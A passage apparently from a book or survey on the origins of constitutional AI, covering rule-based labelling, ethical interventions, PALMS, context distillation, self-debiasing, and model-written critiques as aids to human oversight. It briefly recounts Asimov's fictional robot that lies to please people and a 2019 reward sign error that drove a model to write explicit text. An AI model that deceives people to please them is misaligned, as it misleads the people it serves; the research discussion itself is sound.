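The chatbot used each comment as one training example. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) got much more out of each explanation by turning it into a rule. One of their tasks was to decide whether a news story describes two people as married. An annotator labels a sentence as true and explains that "her husband" occurs within three words of the second person's name. A program converts the explanation into a labelling function, which checks any sentence for that pattern and returns 1 for true, −1 for false, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply.

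A simple parser with 200 rule templates converts the explanations into functions, often incorrectly. Thirty explanations for the marriage task produced 156 candidate functions, of which only 10 per cent were correct. Filters reduced these to 19, of which 84 per cent were correct. One filter discarded functions that gave the wrong label to the sentence the annotator was explaining. For example, if an annotator wrote that a word comes "right before" a name, the parser might interpret this as "to the right of" it, but the resulting function would usually mislabel the annotator's own sentence and be discarded. Other filters removed functions that gave every sentence the same label or duplicated another function.

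The remaining functions label thousands of new sentences and often disagree. A statistical model estimates how reliable each one is from how often it conflicts with the others, and gives it a weight w. If v is a function's vote, the model's probability that the label is true works out as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σwv))

If functions with weights of 1.0 and 0.5 vote for true and one with a weight of 0.8 votes for false, the sum is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the probability of true is about 67 per cent. An ordinary classifier then trains on these soft labels. It can also pick up patterns that none of the explanations mentioned, such as the phrase "could produce a", which it learned was a strong sign in a task about chemicals that cause diseases.

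The next table compares 30 explanations against 60 labels. The two sets took annotators the same time to produce. Scores are out of 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Number of labels with the same effect as 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
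| Interactions between proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Hancock and colleagues report that explanations let people train an equally good classifier 5 to 100 times faster. But that range compares the number of explanations with the number of labels, and an explanation takes twice as long to give as a label, so the speedup in time is about half as large. On the marriage task, ordinary training with 10,000 labels did better than training with 30 explanations.

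A labelling function resembles a principle in constitutional AI, since one sentence from a person determines the labels of many examples. But the parser can only handle terms for things like words, names, and the distances between them. Those terms are enough to explain why a sentence describes a marriage, but not why an answer is condescending.

### Ethical-Advice Taker

A pretrained language model can read any sentence, so its advice doesn't have to follow a special grammar, but the model may not act on it. In *Ethical-Advice Taker*, Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tested whether models would act on sentences about ethics, and described their aim as a return to McCarthy's vision. Bai and colleagues cite this paper and a 2022 paper by Scheurer and others on language feedback as similar to their own work.

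The models in the experiment answer questions by choosing a phrase from a short text. In one case, the text mentions only that an atheist man got off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. The text supports neither answer, so a preference for either man reveals a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues took such questions from an existing collection and added some of their own. They inserted a sentence, called an intervention, before the question. In this example, the intervention says that judging whether someone is a criminal by their religion is discrimination.

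A model that had learned to treat both men equally whenever it saw an extra sentence would pass this test without understanding anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore added cases in which the right response is different:

| What the model reads | What it should do |
|---|---|
| An ethical intervention that fits the question | Give both men the same score |
| An adversarial intervention, which recommends the prejudice | Give the full score to the man it already favours |
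| An irrelevant intervention, such as one about gender when the question concerns religion | Keep its original scores |
| A text that settles the question, for instance by mentioning that the atheist used a fake ID | Choose the atheist, whatever the intervention says |

A model also had to stay about as good at ordinary reading comprehension as before. The adversarial cases test whether the model responds to what a sentence says. They don't imply that a prejudiced model is desirable.

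The researchers wrote 312 interventions covering religion, ethnicity and gender. They measured bias with a number, μ, that shows how strongly a model favours one kind of person over another. It should be 0 after an ethical intervention and 1 after an adversarial one. They averaged over many questions because a model's score for a single question also depends on irrelevant details, such as which person the text mentions first.

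### Models that ignored the advice

The main model was RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Without further training, it didn't become less biased when given ethical interventions, and it didn't respond properly to the other kinds of sentence either. Zhao and colleagues also tried UnifiedQA, a question-answering system based on the much larger language model T5. Its larger versions tended to be more biased and still didn't follow the advice.

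Next, the researchers trained RoBERTa to respond to interventions, using only examples about religion. Each type of intervention had its own loss. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two people, the loss for an ethical intervention is

loss = |s₁ − s₂|

If the scores are 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is 0.5, and training brings the scores closer together. For an adversarial intervention, training raises the score of the person the original model favoured. For an irrelevant intervention, it penalises any change from the original scores. The researchers also mixed in ordinary reading-comprehension questions to preserve the model's other abilities.

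After training on a few thousand examples, RoBERTa responded well to ethical and adversarial interventions about religion, even when the people, questions and interventions were new to it. It also kept its high score on ordinary reading comprehension, but it had trouble recognising irrelevant interventions. The training carried over partly to ethnicity, which Zhao and colleagues consider more similar to religion than gender is, but hardly at all to gender.

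RoBERTa also did poorly on questions about gender when the text gave enough information to answer them. For example, if a text describes one of two people as good at handling money and the question is who was a cashier, choosing that person is not prejudiced. A model that understands the advice should not apply it here, but RoBERTa often failed to favour that person.

These results suggest that RoBERTa had learned how to respond to a certain type of sentence about religion, not how to apply a principle. Its training may have encouraged this, because the formula |s₁ − s₂| already specifies what the model should do after an ethical intervention. The model only has to recognise the type of intervention, without working out what follows from it. McCarthy intended his program to work out such consequences from declarative sentences. In constitutional AI, there is no formula for what "ethical"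 requires, so the model has to apply the word to each answer.

*Ethical-Advice Taker* also differs from constitutional AI in when the model receives advice. An intervention is an instruction that the model reads before answering, and it has no effect once removed from the input. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask a model to criticise or rewrite an answer. Constitutional AI uses both instructions and feedback. A principle is an instruction to the critic, and the resulting critique is feedback on an answer. The 2021 experiment tested the ability to follow such instructions, which the critic needs, and the models lacked it.

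### People still wrote the feedback

In all of these experiments, people wrote the feedback and advice. Weston wrote the teacher's phrases, crowdworkers told the chatbot what it should have said, annotators explained their labels, and Zhao and colleagues wrote their own interventions. People can reuse an instruction, but they have to write new feedback for each mistake. The first stage of constitutional AI involved about 731,000 critiques. At one minute each, a person would need over 12,000 hours to write them, or about six years of full-time work.

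A model could take over this work only if it could apply a principle to a text. RoBERTa's failure doesn't prove that models of the time couldn't have done so as critics, since noticing a fault in an answer can be easier than avoiding it, a difference the chatbot experiment relied on. But a model that fails to apply a warning about religious discrimination when it answers a question is unlikely to point out the discrimination in someone else's answer.

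### Reducing the text to a number

Models can now write feedback in ordinary language, but the system in training may still receive only a number. In the 2026 debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solution that gets two of the judge's eight votes receives the same reward, 0.25, whether the critic found a wrong sign or a missing case.

In the first stage of constitutional AI, the model trains word by word on the revised answer. This preserves more of the critique than a reward of 0.25 would, because the revised answer shows what a better reply looks like.

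## Written principles as the standard for a model's behaviour

A critic needs a standard to judge by. In constitutional AI that standard is a sentence that people wrote, and people had tried to govern machines with written sentences long before 2022. A norm such as "do not help with theft" can do at least four different jobs:

| Use of the norm | Who or what interprets the words | What affects the model's behaviour |
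|---|---|---|
| A rule that a machine executes | A programmer, in advance | A fixed check on its actions or output |
| Guidance for human labellers | A person, for every label | The labels |
| A prompt that shapes answers | The model, while it writes | The sentence itself, or examples of good answers |
| A criterion for judging answers | A model, once an answer exists | The verdicts, if it trains on them |

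Constitutional AI depends on using a norm as a criterion. Most earlier work used norms in the other three ways, each of which fails at a different point.

### Rules that a machine executes

The best-known norms for machines come from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), three laws bind every robot: it may not harm people or let them come to harm, it must obey people unless that would cause harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Many of Asimov's plots depend on what these words mean. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, and the lies hurt them more.

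A programmer who wants a real machine to refuse to help with theft has to replace the word "theft" with conditions that a program can check, for example:

refuse if (the action takes an object) and (someone else owns it) and (the owner has not agreed)

This rule stops a teacher from confiscating a pupil's fireworks, but it allows someone to steal a password, because copying a password doesn't take an object. The programmer can add exceptions, but these will contain words like "reasonable", which the programmer must then define. Even with a perfect definition, the program would need facts it may have no way to find out, such as who owns a bicycle.

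Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built systems with explicit ethical principles in the 2000s. One system, MedEthEx, advised health workers on what to do when a patient refuses treatment. It rated each option from −2 to 2 on how far it satisfied or violated each duty, such as respecting the patient's autonomy or avoiding harm. A learning program used ethicists' verdicts on a few cases to derive a rule for balancing the duties. Roughly, the rule was that the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or forgo a large benefit.

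That principle is precise, and anyone can inspect it, but a person had to supply the numbers. MedEthEx couldn't detect from a patient's words that a refusal came from fear, so the person choosing the inputs still had to interpret the vague term "autonomous".

A word filter avoids the problem because its rule needs no interpretation. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested a list of 403 banned words and phrases on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The filter cut offensive continuations by about a third. But the list included ordinary phrases such as "tied up" and "make me some", and the researchers point out that a model can easily write something offensive using only harmless words. For example, a ban on "steal" would block advice about bicycle locks that used the word, but allow a shoplifting tip about hiding groceries under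 a coat.

### Guidance for human labellers

Developers who use RLHF can write their norms in ordinary language and let labellers interpret them. A labeller who reads "do not help with theft", for example, knows that a question about bicycle locks is fine. The model in training never receives the instructions, only a reward learned from the labels.

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows how indirect this is. In an early experiment with RLHF on language models, the researchers told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. Anyone who had read the instructions would have known something was wrong, but the training process used only the numerical reward.

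Labellers also read the same words differently. In one test, Schick's team asked three crowdworkers per text whether it contained each of six attributes, giving them identical one-line descriptions such as "a threat". They agreed 84.5 per cent of the time, which came to only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human raters can also miss differences between answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked contractors to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers. The contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They blamed the plateau on the simple instructions and the contractors' incentive to finish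 quickly.

Instructions can also be incomplete. A would-be shoplifter might get the reply "I can't answer that", or one that explains who bears the cost of shoplifting and mentions a food bank. Neither reply helps with theft, so a labeller whose only norm is "do not help with theft" has no reason to prefer the second. A gap like this probably helped make Anthropic's April 2022 assistant evasive.

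### Positions written out as answers

Developers can put a norm into the text that the model reads or learns from, without using labels. Zhao and colleagues inserted a sentence about ethics before a question, but it had little effect on the models' answers. Two other projects from 2021 used examples of good answers instead.

The first is PALMS, which Solaiman and Dennison (2021) developed at OpenAI and described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. The process has seven steps:

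1. Choose sensitive topics. They chose eight, including health, terrorism and relationships.
2. Write down a position on each. The position on human characteristics, for instance, is to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. Write questions.
4. Write answers that follow the positions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Test it on new questions.
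7. Find the weak spots, add examples and repeat.

The final dataset had just 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and the other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers because a model trained on one researcher's first attempt had written no better than its examples.

To test the result, three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written position. The table shows the average ratings for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

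| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

That is an average gain of about one point from 80 examples, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. On most tests of other abilities, the model stayed within one percentage point of its old score. A model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia showed a smaller reduction in toxicity, so good writing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The training also improved answers on new subjects, since 34 of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training data. However, the ratings measure only how well the answers fit OpenAI's positions,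 and some answers that fitted better were still bad. When a child described abuse by a teacher, the model gave a better answer than before by telling the child to tell someone, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice.

The researchers never trained the model on the written positions. For the ten targeted questions, they gave the writer an outline of the position but left the outline out of the training data. One question came from someone who wanted to cover a scar left when their spouse hit them. The outline said to refer people to a medical professional and not to encourage alternative remedies. The writer ignored this and gave the number of a domestic violence hotline, which was surely the better answer. The writer had noticed what the outline missed, and the model could learn only from the writer's answer.

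An 81st example showing how to answer someone who wants groceries without paying would leave it unclear whether the model should learn to refuse help with theft, to mention food banks, or to write in a calm tone. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that their examples worked by drawing out similar text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and note that this method could in theory teach nearly any position.

### Context distillation

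Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They began every conversation with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt contains no rules and no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Two of the researchers wrote it in what they call an ad hoc way.

A long prompt takes up part of the text that a model can process at once and makes every answer more expensive. To avoid this, the researchers introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. The model in training minimises

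L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

C is the prompt, X is the text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss is 0 when the two models give every continuation the same probability, even though only the original is given the prompt.

For example, someone asks a model for help taking a neighbour's bicycle, and the model is about to write the first word of its reply.

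| First word | Original model with the prompt | New model before training |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "No" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The loss is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.44. Training lowers it by making "No" more likely and "Sure" less likely.

Fine-tuning on a prompt would have a different effect from context distillation. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns to predict similar lists, but without a prompt it would not be especially likely to start with 64. Context distillation trains the model to continue as if the list were in its prompt, so it would start with 64.

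The researchers put the prompt in front of a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They ran their 52-billion-parameter model over this text and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely candidates for each token. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities.

The prompt and its distilled version had similar effects on many tests, but not all. On about 200 questions where a model had to pick the better of two answers, the prompt improved the scores of larger models more. Scores improved even on questions about harm, although the conversations in the prompt included no examples of it. Contractors slightly preferred the assistant with the prompt to the distilled version, which won 46 per cent of the comparisons.

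The prompted and distilled models also wrote less toxic text than the unmodified model, according to an automatic classifier. Some of this improvement may come from the test prompts, because the researchers gave these two models each test sentence inside a request for a non-toxic completion.

Developers could in principle distil a written constitution in the same way, with "do not help with theft" as part of C. But if the original model ignores that sentence, the new model will learn to ignore it too. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), which proposes a rival method, similarly argues that context distillation can in theory at best match the prompted model. Anthropic's smaller models could still improve a lot, because they learned from the prompted 52-billion-parameter model.

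Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompt might only teach a model to imitate someone who seems honest. Such a model might imply that it can book a flight because a human assistant could. Anthropic used context distillation to prepare the models for its April 2022 work on RLHF. It left the technique out of constitutional AI because Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the models far more.

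### Self-diagnosis

A model that can't follow a norm while writing may still recognise when a finished text breaks it. Schick and colleagues tested this ability, which they called self-diagnosis. They put a text in quotation marks, added the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" and looked at the probabilities that the model gave to two possible next words. If x is the text and y is the description of an attribute,

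p(y | x) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" has 0.04, the result is 0.75.

They used six descriptions adapted from Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues had also used. The description of toxicity, for example, was "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". For each attribute, they collected 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2 models, half that Perspective scored among the most likely to have the attribute and half among the least likely. They then compared each model's answers with Perspective's.

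| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy (per cent) | Correlation with Perspective's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 117 million | No better than chance | Not stated |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 72.7 | 0.51 |
| Largest T5 | 11 billion | 87.3 | 0.74 |

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well the models classify text, because the test used extreme examples, which are easier to classify than borderline ones. The researchers also used 2,000 labelled examples to set the probability threshold for a yes. Perspective makes mistakes too. In an earlier study, its toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human judgments, about the same as GPT-2 XL's correlation with Perspective.

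Larger models seemed to understand the descriptions better. When the researchers replaced the definition of toxicity with just the words "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Format mattered too, since removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model much worse.

### Self-debiasing

Schick's team also used this ability to change what a model writes. Their method, self-debiasing, computes the next word's probabilities twice. In the second run, the program puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the text, which encourages the model to write exactly what the researchers don't want. Words that become more likely in the second run are suspect. For each word w, the program computes

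Δ = P(w | text) − P(w | text with the added sentence)

If Δ is 0 or more, the word keeps its original probability. If Δ is negative, the program multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ), but never by less than 0.01. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

For instance, a word might have a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.30 after the added sentence, so Δ is −0.20. With λ = 10, the program multiplies 0.10 by e^(−2), which gives about 0.014. If no other word became more likely, rescaling raises this to about 0.015. To avoid several attributes at once, the program uses each word's lowest Δ across the descriptions.

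Language models of the time often misunderstood negation, which made the seemingly simpler opening "The following text is not racist" unreliable. People also rarely introduce a text this way unless it might sound racist, so a remark about the weather would be an unusual continuation.

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts that often lead models to write toxic text. The table shows how often its continuations had each of six undesirable attributes, according to Perspective, averaged over the six. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

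| Method | Undesirable (per cent) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 inoffensive documents | 32.8 | 18.8 |
| 403 banned words | 27.2 | Not measured |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

With λ = 10, six short descriptions did about as well as the word list. Higher values of λ did better but made predictions worse. In a check on 100 prompts with λ = 100, crowdworkers found undesirable attributes in 25.2 per cent of the ordinary continuations and 12.7 per cent of the altered ones. They flagged far fewer problems than Perspective did, but the proportional improvement was similar. They also rated the altered text as slightly more fluent.

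### How close is this to an AI feedback label?

Self-diagnosis, like the feedback model in constitutional AI, produces a number between 0 and 1 from the probabilities of two permitted replies. It judges one text at a time rather than comparing two answers, but a program could score two texts and choose the lower-scoring one.

Self-debiasing involves no training. It changes the probabilities of words while the model writes but doesn't update any weights, so once it is switched off, the model is as likely to write a threat as before. It is therefore a sophisticated kind of filter and doesn't count as AI feedback. Schick and colleagues considered generating several texts and discarding the bad ones, but rejected this as inefficient and useless for a model that always produces biased text. They didn't discuss fine-tuning on the good ones. Two of them, Schick and Schütze, had already trained a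 classifier on a language model's soft labels in their work on pattern-exploiting training.

The quality of the labels would have been a problem. GPT-2 XL disagreed with Perspective on more than a quarter of the examples, even though most of them should have been easy. The attributes were also mostly recognisable from a text's wording. "Does the above text contain advice on how to steal?" has the same form as the question about threats, but a model needs more knowledge of the world to answer it.

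A more capable model could answer, but the norm still wouldn't settle unclear cases. Instructions for opening a lock without a key help people who have locked themselves out, and they also help burglars. The word "theft" doesn't determine which description fits, so the model would decide based on what it had learned in pretraining. It might then repeat the same decision in thousands of comparisons without anyone noticing. The reply "I can't answer that" would also pass every time, as it does with human labellers.

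### Who chooses the principles?

Whoever writes a principle has a great deal of influence once a model can apply it thousands of times. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, and they contrasted this with the careful design of the rules for Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue assistant. They thought future principles should also vary with where and how people use a model, and that these short texts deserve close study.

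It isn't clear how much each principle mattered. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the critique stage, harmlessness scores hardly changed, perhaps because many of the 16 principles were very similar and the model relied mostly on what it had already learned about harm. But rewording some of the principles used to compare answers seemed to make the assistant less accusatory.

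Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on US law and international human rights, which they described as the perspective they felt able to represent. Under one position, the model should oppose unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment, and a footnote extends this to traditional herbal medicine. Many people would disagree about that position. They acknowledged that no single organisation should decide how models behave everywhere, and that positions for large groups can marginalise minorities. Because "lack of a position is still a position", they didn't think developers could avoid the problem by staying silent.

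The values of people other than a document's writers also matter. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that PALMS also depends on the values of its engineers, its writer and the people who rated its output, 74 per cent of whom were white. Constitutional AI needs fewer writers and raters for harmlessness, so more depends on the people who choose the principles and on the text that the model learned from.

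Better methods for instilling values don't help developers choose which values to instil. Askell and colleagues warned that developers could use an efficient method to build systems for censorship or oppression as easily as helpful ones. They also argued that no system can be fully aligned with two people whose wishes conflict, such as a thief and the thief's neighbour. They concluded that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

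In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. Most of it explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, leaves the model to weigh them. Reasons help a model interpret vague words. For example, a model that knows why theft is wrong has a basis for deciding how to answer a question about locks that could come from a burglar or a homeowner. But this approach also gives the model more room for interpretation, and Anthropic still has the final say over the text.

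Legal scholars have long studied this combination of general language and powerful interpreters. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a language model to a judge and its training data to precedent. Nobody can foresee every situation a rule will have to cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attributed this to our "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning that we don't know what will happen and haven't decided what we would want if it did. Courts make a rule more definite by applying it case by case, and Caputo suggests that alignment should likewise combine principles with decided cases. He also asks how democratic societies can bind interpreters who face situations no lawmaker anticipated.

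Unlike a judge, who gives reasons that other people can criticise and later judges can follow, the basic feedback model in Anthropic's 2022 procedure gave only a pair of probabilities for each comparison. If it classed one answer about locks as helping with theft, that had no effect on how it assessed a similar answer later. The closest thing to precedent was the few worked examples in its prompt.

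## Why the ideas were not combined before 2022

By the end of 2021, researchers had trained language models on other models' verdicts, turned a model's probabilities into soft labels, proposed systems that point out flaws in their own answers, and written norms for AI systems in plain English. Nobody had joined these ideas into one procedure. Four explanations are plausible:

- Models weren't good enough. They couldn't yet judge an answer by a written principle or improve it in response to criticism.
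- Researchers had a different aim. They wanted to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge, whereas people can easily judge most harmful chat answers.
- Researchers wanted people to give the verdicts and designed their methods accordingly.
- The working parts didn't exist together. These were RLHF for language models, a large stock of provocative prompts, and models that follow instructions.

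All four explanations may be partly true, but they imply different outcomes for an earlier attempt. An attempt in 2020 would have failed, however well planned, if models were the obstacle, but it might have worked if researchers just had another aim.

### How well models recognised harm

Bai and colleagues first used 438 pairs of answers to test whether a language model could stand in for a crowdworker. Askell and colleagues had written 221 of the pairs in 2021. By late 2022, models picked the better answer in well over 90 per cent of those, so Bai's team wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtler harms. Some of these contrasted an evasive answer with one that was both harmless and helpful.

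Larger models did better, and written reasoning significantly improved their scores. Averaging the probabilities from five separate pieces of reasoning raised the scores slightly further. Even then, the largest model only came close to preference models trained on human labels.

In another test, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 red-team conversations from the two ends of a harmfulness scale. Worked examples and written reasoning both raised accuracy significantly.

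So models got better at judging harm as they grew, as Schick's team had found for toxic text in 2021. But the improvement was gradual, and these tests don't show a size below which a model's judgments would be useless for training. A preference model trained on those judgments can also average out many of the mistakes if they are independent.

### Did the critiques matter?

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique before each revision was necessary by also having models revise their answers without one. A preference model trained on human comparisons then scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for small models, but at most slightly higher for large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept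 the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help uncover subtler harms.

A revision can improve on an answer despite a bad critique because the instruction to revise already contains the standard. One such instruction is to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. A model that understands these words may not need a separate list of its mistakes. Large models probably gained little from critiques because they could already fix blatant harm without them. The 438 comparisons were harder, which may be why written reasoning helped large models with them.

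These results suggest that criticism, which is central to debate, contributed little to the first stage at full size. Most of the improvement must have come from the model following a written instruction to rewrite its answer. The second stage reduced harm further without any critiques. However, Bai and colleagues compared revisions rather than finished assistants, and they warn that high preference-model scores are less reliable. They also didn't test critiques separately on subtle harms, where a critique has more to add.

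### The steps of 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022, following work from 2021 on "scratchpads", in which models write out intermediate steps. In May, other researchers showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could prompt such reasoning without worked examples. Anthropic later used that sentence with its feedback model.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (April 2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested whether models can act on criticism. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, along with instructions for a model to remove up to three specific ones. The model succeeded only if its new sentence exactly matched the correct one. The table shows success rates in per cent.

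| Parameters (estimated) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. That training did not improve performance on this task at the two larger model sizes, while model size had a very large effect.

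Scheurer and colleagues then used feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT wrote a summary.
2. A person commented on it.
3. InstructGPT wrote 20 revised versions.
4. A program picked the version whose meaning was closest to the comment.
5. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen versions, using 100 comments in all.

People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51 per cent of the time, and to summaries from a model fine-tuned on unrevised summaries 57 per cent of the time. With only 100 test posts, both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the second result could be chance. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, a 2023 follow-up, used 698 test samples. It also found that revision without feedback worked better than it had in 2022, which fits Anthropic's result for large models.

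This procedure is very close to the first stage of constitutional AI, except that a person writes the comment. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced that person with a model in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned models to criticise summaries, using critiques that people had written. Labellers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than labellers without help. When a summary contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, labellers found it 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without.

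Large models could also improve their own summaries, while small ones gained little or nothing from revising. Revising with a critique worked better than revising directly only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Picking the best of several direct revisions may have worked even better. Anthropic's finding that critiques helped small models most seems to conflict with these results. The results may differ because Anthropic's instructions named the kinds of harm to look for, whereas a model critiquing a summary has to work out what the summary got wrong or left out.

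Saunders and colleagues believed that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". They also compared how well models detect a flaw with how well they describe it, and found no clear sign that description was catching up as models grew. This implies that even large models detect flaws they don't describe, which favours the second stage of constitutional AI, where the feedback model only has to choose between two answers.

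In July, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models' probabilities can be trusted. They sorted a model's predictions into ten equal groups by probability and computed

calibration error = average over the groups of |predicted probability − share that were correct|

If a group's average prediction is 90 per cent but only 70 per cent of its answers are correct, that group contributes 0.2. In models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the error on multiple-choice questions fell as size increased, and worked examples reduced it further. The format also mattered a great deal, because the model had to see all the options, labelled with letters, before it chose one. Anthropic's feedback model later used this format, and Bai and colleagues cite the July result to justify soft labels.

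Models had more difficulty judging their own free-form answers because they tend to rate those answers as plausible. This bias may matter less when a feedback model compares two answers from the same assistant, since the bias should favour both.

Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue assistant, followed in September. Bai and colleagues compare its rules to their own principles, but Sparrow still needed human judgements as training labels.

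### A different aim

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling were meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Using a model to judge answers that people could judge themselves, such as a reply to someone who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, saves labour and makes the standard easier to change, but it doesn't solve the problem of judging those harder tasks.

The OpenAI work on critiques is a good test of this explanation, because Saunders and colleagues had capable models by June 2022. Their model could criticise an answer, rewrite it, and estimate the probability that it contained a flaw. They used that probability to choose the best of several revisions. Fine-tuning a model on the chosen revisions would have produced something close to the first stage of constitutional AI. But they were looking for ways to help people evaluate difficult work, such as complex code,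 and they cite amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as earlier forms of that idea. A different aim could therefore keep researchers from trying constitutional AI even when their models were good enough.

Some researchers had an aim like Anthropic's before 2022 but didn't combine the ideas either. In 2020, Peng and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to describe less antisocial behaviour, and they used a classifier trained on a comic strip as the judge. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison wanted GPT-3 to answer sensitive questions better, and they hired a writer. No GPT-2-sized model available in 2020 could read and apply a principle about conduct, so none could have replaced Peng's classifier.

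### Keeping people in the loop

Some researchers had good reasons for wanting people to give the verdicts. In recursive reward modeling, the user's judgement ties each new agent to what the user wants. If a model gives the verdict instead, its mistakes become part of the standard the agent is trained to meet.

Bai and colleagues shared some of this concern. They warned that their approach automates decisions further and may obscure them, and that developers could more easily deploy systems whose behaviour people have never properly observed. They removed human labels for harm as a deliberate extreme, to test whether that could work, but their long-term goal was to make human supervision more effective, not to eliminate it.

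But earlier researchers were willing to replace people in practice. The 2018 amplification experiments used scripts in place of the human, and Irving and colleagues expected a model to judge most debates. That model would have learned from human verdicts on other debates, whereas Anthropic's feedback model had no comparable training.

The case for caution also depended on how good the models were. In 2021, Wang and colleagues warned against using GPT-3 to label toxic language because it wasn't reliable enough. The 438 comparisons provided some evidence that models could recognise harm, which weakened that objection.

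### Parts that arrived separately

RLHF reached language models in stages. According to Lambert and colleagues, work in 2019 had people choose from batches of four completions, and work in 2020 switched to pairs and concentrated on summaries. Systems that browse the web, answer general questions and chat came later. The other parts also existed in rougher forms before Anthropic combined them:

| Part | Earlier version | Version in constitutional AI |
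|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | Summaries, 2020 | A general chat assistant |
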